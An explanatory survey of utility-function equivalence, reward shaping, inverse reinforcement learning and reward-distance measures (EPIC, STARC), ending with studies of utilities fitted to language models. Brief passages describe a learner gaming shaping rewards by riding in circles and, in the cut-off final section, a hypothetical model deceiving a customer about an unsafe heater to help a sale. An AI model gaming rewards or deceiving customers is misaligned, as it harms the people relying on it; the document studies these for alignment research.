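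Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent who assigns a utility of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. She is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 5/8 chance of chocolate with a 3/8 chance of nothing. If we double her utilities and add 10, they become 10, 20 and 26. The chance of chocolate that makes her indifferent is (20 − 10)/(26 − 10) = 10/16, which is still 5/8. We can learn only two things from the three numbers: she prefers chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to nothing, and the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 percent of the step from nothing to vanilla. We can't say that chocolate is worth 1.6 times as much to her as vanilla, because on the second scale the ratio is 1.3.

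Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Suppose U and V both represent an agent's preferences, and she prefers x to y. For any z that she ranks between them, there is a probability λ such that she is indifferent between z and a gamble that gives her x with probability λ and y otherwise. Both functions must give z the same utility as the gamble:

U(z) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y)

V(z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y)

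Solving the first equation for λ and substituting the result into the second gives

V(z) = αU(z) + β, where α = [V(x) − V(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)]

Both functions rank x above y, so α is positive. The values of α and β are the same for every z. If z is better than x or worse than y, the same reasoning works with z as one of the prizes.

The proof relies on the agent's preferences among all possible gambles. Knowing only a few of her choices determines her utility function less precisely. An agent who assigned chocolate a utility of 8.1 instead of 8 would usually make the same choices, but unlike the original agent, she would prefer a 62 percent chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain.

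Denti also proves that if one expected utility maximiser shares all of another's indifferences, he cannot share some of her preferences and be indifferent about the rest. Suppose a second agent agrees with the first about everything, except that he doesn't care whether he gets vanilla or chocolate. He must still be indifferent between vanilla and the 5/8 chance of chocolate, because she is. But since vanilla is as good as chocolate to him, he can accept a 3/8 risk of getting nothing only if getting nothing is just as good too. He is therefore indifferent to everything.

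### Rewards spread over time

Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each step from a state s to a next state s′, rather than to final outcomes. Many different reward functions can then lead to the same behaviour.

Engineers discovered some of the possibilities when they added rewards to speed up learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a program from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

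Klassen's simplified version has four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every step towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and can accumulate unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal.

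Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the bicycle. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back loses 2 overall, just as it did without any bonuses. Every route from the first position to the goal gains 9 in bonuses, so the bonuses don't change which route is best.

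With discounting, the bonuses along an endless path s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the later terms cancel, and the agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from shaping and multiplication by a positive number, any change to the reward function can make an agent choose badly in some environment.

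Shaping is another form of the added constant that von Neumann and Morgenstern already allowed. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider an agent's preferences among gambles over whole histories, where the utility of a history is its total discounted reward. They prove that a positive affine transformation of this utility amounts to scaling the rewards and shaping them with a potential that is the same in every possible starting state. The discounted shaping rewards along each history then add up to the same constant. Rewards for moves that can never happen are also free to vary.

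A difference in rewards can also look like a difference in beliefs. Many programs keep an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to, starting from an initial guess. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a program with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one without them whose initial estimates include the potential. The two programs also behave alike under a broad range of rules for choosing actions. Giving a program a bonus for approaching the goal can therefore have the same effect as starting it with higher estimates of the reward it will get when it is near the goal.

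### Same for what purpose

Skalse and colleagues show that how much a reward function can vary depends on what has to stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the result for the ranking of policies, shown in the second row of the table.

| What has to stay the same | Permitted changes to the reward function |
|---|---|
| Preferences among gambles over whole histories | Scaling, and shaping with the same potential at every start |
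| The ranking of all policies | Scaling, any shaping, and redistribution |
| The choices of an agent that errs less when more is at stake | Any shaping, and redistribution |
| The set of best policies | Anything that leaves the same actions best in each state |

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a door leads to the kitchen half the time and to the cellar half the time. A reward of 1 for either room is then equivalent to 11 for the kitchen and −9 for the cellar, because a robot can only choose whether to open the door. The first row of the table excludes redistribution because a gamble could offer the kitchen for certain.

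Scaling is missing from the third row because the agent's mistakes show how much it cares. If all the rewards doubled, this agent would make fewer mistakes. An observer who knows exactly how its errors depend on the stakes can therefore learn more from its noisy choices than from perfect ones.

The last row is the most permissive. Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently, which matters if the agent fails to find the best one.

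Functions that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. In the door example, rewards of 1 + k for the kitchen and 1 − k for the cellar average 1 for any k. If the robot moves to a house where the door leads to the kitchen 60 percent of the time, the average becomes 1 + 0.2k, which can be any number because k can be. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that every reward function has an equivalent one whose averages, for the actions whose results have changed, take any values we choose. Shaping avoids this problem because its terms cancel along every path as long as the discount factor stays the same.

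Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, it wants both.

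They conclude that two reward functions differ only if some environment could separate them. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are the same as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because no environment could do so. When rewards depend only on the state, and the experimenter may vary both the environment and the discount factor, they prove that two functions are inseparable if and only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Their method for finding the function uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles. The experimenter identifies the best and worst states, then lets the agent choose between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between those two.

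Sometimes an experimenter can find even the scale of a utility function. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds a person's own unknown rewards to the known rewards of a task. Two candidates for the unknown rewards lead to the same best policies in every task only if they differ by a constant, because the known rewards supply a unit, as money does when someone names a price. The experimenter does not always need many environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that are rewarded for varying their actions as well as for results. Observing such an agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can reveal its rewards up to a constant.

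### How finely to divide outcomes

These results all assume a list of outcomes or states. Ordinary utility theory can represent the sick woman's preference for holding a belief only if the list has separate entries for "recovering while deceived" and "recovering while knowing the truth". Two women may have the same utilities on a list without this distinction and different ones on a list with it, so we can compare their utility functions only after choosing a list that covers what both of them care about.

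Dividing outcomes can make strange preferences consistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains. No utility function fits these preferences, since staying at home would have to have a higher utility than itself.

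The problem disappears if staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Maurice then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome highest, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and the cowardly option of staying at home after turning down the mountains. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking.

The same move would also make the preferences of Herb, Filipović's investor, consistent. Herb wants only a good return, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" and "Fiat instead of Renault" are different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a circle. Any circle of preferences can be removed this way, so if outcomes may be divided without limit, expected utility theory rules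 out no preferences.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this problem against the popular moderate Humean position that no preference is irrational by itself, but some combinations are. If moderate Humeans allow every division, no combination is irrational. To forbid some divisions, they have to call a single preference irrational, such as preferring Fiat to Fiat merely because a different share was on offer.

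Broome accepts such verdicts. He proposes that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one, and he thinks this depends on whether one is better. Maurice may therefore divide the outcome if staying at home really is cowardly, since that would make the evening worse. The availability of Volkswagen doesn't make a share in Fiat any worse, so Herb has no such grounds for dividing his outcome.

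Filipović objects that this rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice spends an evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and feels silly after refusing to visit any. To decide whether that makes the evening worse, we first need to know whether it is reasonable for him to care about feeling silly. And if his feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred does not.

Under Broome's rule, whether the sick woman's choice can be rational depends on whether dying confident is better than dying in doubt. She would rather keep her confidence and expect 0.28 than take the drug and expect 0.35. If dying confident is better, she may treat the two deaths as different outcomes, and her choice can be rational. Otherwise they are the same outcome, and she has chosen the option with the lower expectation.

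James Dreier tried to keep the moderate position by asking about choices that nobody can face. Maurice prefers home to Rome when those are his options, and Rome to mountaineering. To be consistent, he should prefer staying home after turning down only Rome to going mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly once mountaineering is an option. But he can imagine how he would feel about staying home if it weren't cowardly. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent, so the consistency requirement does rule out some preferences.

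Mamou (2018) gives a counterexample to Dreier's test in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing and would choose it over home in any case. Her special reason concerns Rome, which makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She fails the test Dreier uses for Maurice, yet she seems perfectly rational. Dreier can reply that for her the test should divide Rome instead of home, and she would probably pass that version. Herb is a harder case for Dreier, because he may sincerely prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, and then he passes the test too.

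Philip Pettit holds that people want an outcome because of its properties. The same trip to the cinema can attract John as entertainment and repel him because it will disappoint his mother. On this view, we should divide outcomes by the properties that move the agent, which we discover through our everyday understanding of people. If Herb cares only about returns, we have no basis for dividing his Fiat shares into different outcomes. But decision theory then depends on everyday psychology to determine what counts as an outcome. Pettit accepts this dependence, while Mamou finds it poorly supported.

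Mamou thinks a description should include everything relevant to the agent before anyone applies the theory, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are good. Filipović replies that Herb would call the alternatives to Fiat highly relevant, and suggests giving up fine divisions and accepting that rules such as transitivity hold in some areas of choice but not in others.

Someone who only wants to describe an agent can treat two outcomes as different whenever the agent cares about the difference. Someone judging whether she is rational has less freedom to do this. But dividing outcomes too finely is a problem for description too, because a utility function that treats every outcome as new in every choice fits whatever the agent has done so far and can't be used to predict what she will do next.

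### Ends that refer to the agent

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same fatal illness and there is only one dose of the cure. If each wants "that I survive", they want the same thing in one sense and opposite things in another. If both want "that Ann survives", they have no conflict.

| Who survives | Ann wants "that I survive" | Ben wants "that I survive" | Either wants "that Ann survives" |
|---|---|---|---|
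| Only Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Turning Ann's first column into Ben's would require multiplying by −1, which a positive affine transformation does not allow. Their utility functions look identical only if we write the outcomes from each person's own point of view, with "I survive" as a single entry. This helps us predict that Ann and Ben will behave alike when each is alone with a dose. To predict whether they will fight over a dose, we need to specify who survives in each outcome.

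Philosophers draw a similar distinction, due to Thomas Nagel, between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Distinction* (2018) bases the distinction on whether a reason contains an indexical relation between the agent and what she cares about. An indexical is a word such as "I" or "my", whose reference depends on who uses it. "She is my daughter" is therefore an agent-relative reason, while "she is a child in danger" is agent-neutral.

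Wanting to hold a certain belief is usually self-referring. The woman who wants to die confident wants confidence for herself, not for people in general. Another patient with the same wish would compete with her only if the hypnotist had just one appointment left. A reinforcement-learning agent that maximises its own reward signal has the same kind of goal, so two exact copies may compete for whatever controls the signals. Conversely, if Ann and Ben both want Ann to survive, they can still disagree about which doctor to trust, but better information could settle the disagreement.

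Some economists have tried to show that everyone shares the same deeper preferences by treating the causes of people's preferences as part of the options they rank. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this is a mistake. Suppose Ann likes the sea because she grew up beside it, while Ben grew up inland and likes hills. Both can rank the option "living by the sea after growing up there", but their own childhoods still influence how they rank it, so Ben can like it less than Ann does.

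### Whether there is anything to share

So far, "the same utility function" has meant that two functions lead to the same preferences. Whether that is enough depends on what a utility function is. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic view, on which credences and utilities are real psychological states, with a behaviouristic view, on which they only represent an agent's preferences. Most philosophers hold the mentalistic view, while most economists hold the behaviouristic one. Okasha thinks the mentalistic view is better for describing people, but argues that we need the behaviouristic view to say how people should choose.

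On the behaviouristic view, two agents share a utility function if the same one fits the choices of both, even if neither has any numbers in her head. These choices have to include the ones they would make in situations they never face. Otherwise, an agent who had made only one choice in her life would share a utility function with nearly everyone.

On the mentalistic view, if two people would make all the same choices, that is good evidence that they share a utility function, but it does not guarantee it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that several versions of the theory, including one with state-dependent utility, can yield the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A mentalist can still treat utility functions that differ only by an affine transformation as the same function in different notation, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different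 scales for the same real temperature.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even theorists who want to explain choices in terms of everyday beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in their models behaviourally. She disagrees with the many mentalists who argue that only real states of mind could explain why people choose as they do.

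The two views often agree in practice. A patient who wants confidence for its own sake and one who wants it for her health may act alike today, but they would respond differently to the drug, so even a behaviourist can say that they want different things. The views disagree when two agents would make the same choice in every situation. Wiewiora's two programs, for example, behave identically but have different reward functions in their code.

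The paralysed man's wife is a human example. Another woman might make all the same bets on his recovery, but have a credence of 0.9 that he will recover and value money equally whether or not he does. If bets were the only possible evidence, a behaviourist would see no difference between the two women. The husband's employer needs to distinguish them, because only the second thinks he will recover.

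## How far apart two utility functions are

If no rescaling turns one agent's utility function into another's, the two agents want different things. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't measure how different their preferences are, because the result depends on the scales we chose. For example, an agent who assigns 0 and 1 to two outcomes has the same preferences as one who assigns them 0 and 1,000, although the numbers are far apart. Numbers can also be close when preferences are opposed, as when one agent assigns the outcomes 0 and 0.001 and another assigns them 0 and −0.001.

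The same freedom of scale makes it hard to compare how much different people would gain. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug for two patients. Death has a utility of 0 for both, while recovery has a utility of 1 for the first patient and 10 for the second. This doesn't show that the second patient would gain more from the drug, because dividing all his utilities by 10 would leave his choices the same.

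### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The economist Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that comparisons of utility between people have any empirical meaning. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", he wrote. His reason was that neither can look into the other's mind. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, traces the thought back to William Stanley Jevons, who suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If the more sensitive person felt everything more strongly by the same proportion, she would make the same choices as anyone else with her tastes, so nobody could discover the difference.

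List separates three things people may want to compare: levels (Ann is better off than Ben), units (Ann would gain twice as much as Ben), and positions relative to a neutral point (Ann's life is good and Ben's is bad). He then works out which of these comparisons different kinds of evidence would settle.

| Evidence about each person | Comparisons it settles |
|---|---|
| Rankings of outcomes | None |
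| Choices among gambles | None |
| Rankings, plus an outward sign of how good each outcome feels | Levels, if the sign works alike in everyone |
| Choices among gambles, plus an outward sign of how large each gain feels | Units, if the sign works alike in everyone |
| Rankings, plus an outward sign of whether an outcome feels good, neutral or bad | Positions relative to the neutral point, if the sign works alike in everyone |

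Smiles, heartbeats or brain activity might indicate how much utility a person has, but no evidence can show that they relate to utility in the same way in everyone. A sceptic can multiply Ann's utilities by 10 and still account for her smiles by supposing that she needs ten times as much utility to smile.

List thinks this makes comparisons underdetermined by the evidence rather than impossible. He draws on W. V. Quine's example of a foreign speaker who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and on Quine's view nothing the speaker does will settle which. Translators still choose "rabbit" because it is simpler. In 1955, John Harsanyi defended comparisons of utility on similar grounds, calling a hidden difference between people who behave alike "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". The sceptic can answer that we have no scientific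 reason to assume anything here, including sameness. List also suggests stipulating that certain conditions, such as severe deprivation and having everything one needs, are each worth the same to everybody. This is openly a moral decision, and it needs no evidence beyond people's choices.

Harsanyi also proposed a thought experiment in which someone choosing between giving Ann a garden and giving Ben a piano imagines having an equal chance of becoming either of them, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. If the chooser prefers the gamble in which Ann gets the garden to the one in which Ben gets the piano, the garden must be a bigger gain for Ann than the piano would be for Ben.

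This runs into the same difficulty as the case of the paralysed man's wife. "Being Ann" and "being Ben" are like two states of the world, and what a prize is worth depends on the state. Doubling Ben's utilities while halving the weight on becoming Ben would lead to the same choices. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, connects this problem with Prasanta Pattanaik's critique of Harsanyi. Hammond lets the imagined chooser also choose her probability of becoming each person, and argues that this leads to a unique way of comparing both levels and units. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, is less hopeful, and concludes that several recent models, like Harsanyi's, can't compare how strongly different people prefer things. It is also hard to know what Ann would be imagining if she imagined having none of her own tastes or memories.

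A more modest approach measures everyone's utility in units of the same commodity. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), a utility difference of t is, for each person, the value to her of t more units of a chosen commodity. If the commodity is money and Ann would pay 100 for the garden while Ben would pay 50 for the piano, the garden counts for twice as much. The paper does not claim that equal numbers stand for equal feelings. The method also requires that there be no wealth effects, which is hard to satisfy with money because Ann may offer more only because she is rich.

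Kenneth Arrow proved that if we know only how each person ranks the options, no rule for combining the rankings meets four mild conditions: it works for any set of preferences, follows unanimous preferences, ranks two options only by how people rank those two, and has no dictator. List notes that adding any one of his three kinds of comparison makes such a rule possible. In his comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), which dates from 1938, Robbins, however, called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

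### How the choice of scale decides the result

Someone who wants to add up utilities without settling these questions can put every utility function on a standard scale. Unfortunately, different standards can favour different outcomes. Take two agents and four outcomes:

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent | Total, same range | Total, same variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
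| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Range normalisation sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Both agents' utilities already have this form, so we can simply add them, and B wins. Variance normalisation divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, so that both agents' utilities have the same spread. The standard deviations here are about 0.42 and 0.5, and after dividing by them, A wins.

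A beats B whenever the first agent's numbers get more than about 1.11 (1/0.9) times the weight of the second agent's. Range normalisation weights the two equally, so B wins. Variance normalisation gives the first agent 1.19 times the weight, so A wins. She cares a lot about only one outcome in four, so most of her numbers lie close together and have to be scaled up more to reach the standard spread.

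Variance normalisation depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose A is a holiday in Spain, and someone lists flying on Tuesday and flying on Wednesday as separate outcomes, though neither agent cares about the day. The first agent now has two outcomes she loves instead of one, so her standard deviation rises to 0.47, while the second agent's falls slightly to 0.49. The totals become 2.11 for A and 2.25 for B, so B wins. Such duplicates don't affect range normalisation, because they don't change anyone's best or worst outcome.

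But range normalisation gives extreme utilities a lot of influence. If we add an outcome E, with a utility of 0 for the first agent and −1 for the second, the second agent's range doubles and her normalised utilities for A, B, C and D become 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A's total rises to 1.5 while B's stays at 1.1, even though nobody would choose E, because D is at least as good for both agents. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out this sensitivity to outcomes that nobody would choose, and credits Arrow with noticing it in 1951. Such additions can also change the result under variance normalisation, though in this example A wins with or without E.

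Another method gives each agent the same gap between her best outcome and her average one. This gap is what an agent who had been choosing at random would gain by discovering her own tastes. B wins easily by this method, with 2.14 to A's 1.38. However, the method treats likes and dislikes unequally. We would expect reversing both agents' preferences to reverse the combined ranking, as it does under range and variance normalisation. Under this method, the ranking starts as B, C, A, D, but reversing the preferences makes it D, C, B, A instead of D, A, C, B.

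One practical reason to normalise in some way, mentioned in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that it stops people from outweighing everyone else by reporting enormous utilities. People can still exaggerate in subtler ways. Under range normalisation, for example, the first agent could turn B's victory into a tie by claiming to get nothing from B. List reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 is justified if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, but that preference satisfaction is not what matters morally.

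### From adding to measuring distance

We can say how similar two agents' preferences are without knowing whose gains matter more. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this geometrically. A utility function over four outcomes is a point in four-dimensional space. Fixing the utility of one outcome at 0 removes the arbitrary constant, and dividing by the length of the resulting vector removes the arbitrary scale. Every set of preferences is then a point on the surface of a sphere, except complete indifference, which stays at the centre. Similar preferences are close together on the surface, and opposite preferences are on opposite sides.

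A common version of this idea uses the correlation ρ between two agents' utilities, which ignores constants and positive scaling. The Pearson distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for identical preferences, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The two agents above have a correlation of −0.53 and a distance of 0.88. This measure has the same weakness as variance normalisation, since listing the two flights separately raises the distance to 0.90.

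These distances leave Robbins's objection unanswered. Jevons's thousandfold-sensitive person would be at distance 0 from an ordinary person with the same tastes.

### EPIC

Machine learning engineers need a way to measure this distance because they often train a program to estimate a reward function from human choices. They usually check the estimate by training an agent on it and seeing how the agent behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows why this check can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent will still go to A. If A later becomes unavailable, it will go to C, which the user likes least.

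They propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the reward functions directly. Its first step removes shaping, the bonuses that cancel out along every path. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random and E is the average over them. If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s, it lowers the average of those rewards by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the bonus for arriving there in the same way. EPIC's other step takes the Pearson distance between the adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of moves, which removes scale.

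In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between two reward functions that looked quite different but differed only in scale and shaping. Two other reward functions were 0.27 apart, although the same route was best under both when every move succeeded. If the agent could slip, the best route under one of them took a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

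EPIC also limits regret, which is the reward an agent loses, by the standards of the true function, by optimising another one. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true rewards and γ is the discount factor. K is larger when the sample neglects moves that the agents would make after training. With nine states, five actions, a uniform sample and a γ of 0.99, K can be as high as 405, and the distance is then multiplied by 648,000 × ‖R‖. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance approaches 0, but for a distance like 0.27 it may rule out nothing.

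The sample also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to defeat their own measure. It matches the true reward in a maze, except that it gives an even larger reward at a spot far from the route to the goal. The table compares it with two learned reward functions. The last column shows the true reward earned by agents trained on each function. Agents trained on the true reward itself earn −5.2.

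| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, mixture | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned by imitating an expert | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks closer to the true reward than either learned function when the comparison uses random moves or an expert's moves, because neither kind of sample often includes the false goal. Only the mixture, which gets past the wall and then wanders, reaches the false goal often enough to reveal the difference. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats a reward function as a black box can assess it only on the moves the test includes.

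Because EPIC samples more widely, it also evaluates reward functions on moves that can't happen, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes this because a learned function is often inaccurate on such moves, which its training never covered. The paper's alternative, DARD, takes account of how the environment works.

### STARC

STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances that removes more before comparing. It removes shaping and also redistribution between the possible results of an action. One way to do both is to replace each reward with

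E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy would earn from state s, and the average is over the states S′ that action a can actually lead to. STARC then divides the adjusted rewards by a measure of their overall size and takes the distance between the results.

Two reward functions have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The regret bound is also stronger than EPIC's. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true function R₁. If the other function, R₂, ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

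J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × distance

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two functions. The middle term is the difference between the best and worst an agent could do, so the bound concerns the share of everything at stake. EPIC's bound uses the size of the rewards instead, which can be huge even when the agent's choices make little difference to the total. Skalse and colleagues also prove a bound in the other direction: some switch that R₂ approves must lose at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A large STARC distance is therefore never a false alarm about the worst case. They show too that any distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

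EPIC could not provide the lower bound because it is meant to apply to every environment. Gleave and colleagues note that if each action led to a random state, all policies would earn the same reward, so a mistake about the reward would do no harm. STARC can guarantee the bound because it fixes one environment, but the guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. For example, the two sets of rewards for the kitchen and the cellar have a STARC distance of 0 when the door leads to each room equally often, but they may be far apart if it leads to the kitchen more often.

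Skalse and colleagues tested how well such distances predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. The correlation also depended on how size was measured. Another choice raised STARC's to 0.873, while one variant of EPIC fell to 0.052.

In large environments, the distance has to be estimated, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot arm, a reward function that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a function with an extra target, 1.38 for a random function and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true one. The functions are in the right order, which is enough for choosing the best of several learned functions but not for deciding whether the best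 one is close enough to the true one to trust.

### Utilities estimated from language models

Nobody writes down a reward function for what a language model prefers, so researchers have to estimate one from its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.

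They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of these probabilities, so the fitted utilities have no natural scale either.

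Larger models gave more consistent answers. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, fell below 1 percent for the largest. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

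Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities using cosine similarity, which ignores scale. Larger models had considerably more similar utilities than smaller ones, even across developers. The researchers suspect the cause is overlapping training data. They also had one model play various politicians, which gives some idea of what the numbers mean. The correlation was 0.98 between its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. Similarity between models is not evidence that they resemble people, and some of the shared preferences were disturbing. By GPT-4o's fitted utilities, for example, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

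On close questions, GPT-4o tended to pick the option labeled "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labeled "B", regardless of which outcome the label stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and they count it as a 50–50 choice by averaging over both orders. Averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting answers left out of the fit, which supports their interpretation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) more strictly treats a choice that flips with the order of the options as a response to the form of the question, not a preference. It tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Most were very stable under a change of labels when the delay was one of the study's reference points, but less stable at delays between those points. Some models' preference for the later reward also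 shifted by more than 20 percentage points from one scenario to another.

Two other papers from 2026 support the claim that models rank outcomes consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 89 percent in each of the four subjects tested. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, eight models compared films. Their rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 from run to run, and the four large models' rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across wordings of the question.

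But when Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically varied the options in *Incoherent Values?*, they found significant incoherence in even the most capable models. Capability did not seem to produce coherence, though models were more coherent when they had time to reason. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent the models are.

Both sets of results could be right, because a consistent ranking contains less information than a utility function. If a model always chose x over y, we would know that x has the higher utility, but not how much higher. Cosine similarity depends on the gaps between utilities, which *Utility Engineering* estimates largely from how often a model changes its choice between the same two options, assuming that this variation follows a bell curve.

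Asking for dollar amounts tests the gaps between utilities more directly. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had models read a description of a person's tastes and estimate what items were worth to her in dollars. If a model values a kettle at $40 and a toaster at $25, it should also say that $15 would make up for getting the toaster instead of the kettle. The models' answers were not consistent in this way. The test covered models' judgments of someone else's tastes, not their own, but an engineer who used those dollar values to make decisions for her could get different results by asking the question differently.

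Even stable answers may not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. Two models could therefore give similar answers to hypothetical questions but act differently when given tasks.

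## Telling a false belief from a different aim in language models

Suppose a language model tells a customer that a heater is safe when it isn't. The model may have learned something false about the heater, or it may know the heater is unsafe and be trying to help the shop make a sale. Correct information would fix only the first problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and aims, so researchers try to hold one fixed while they change the other.

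### Changing the incentive

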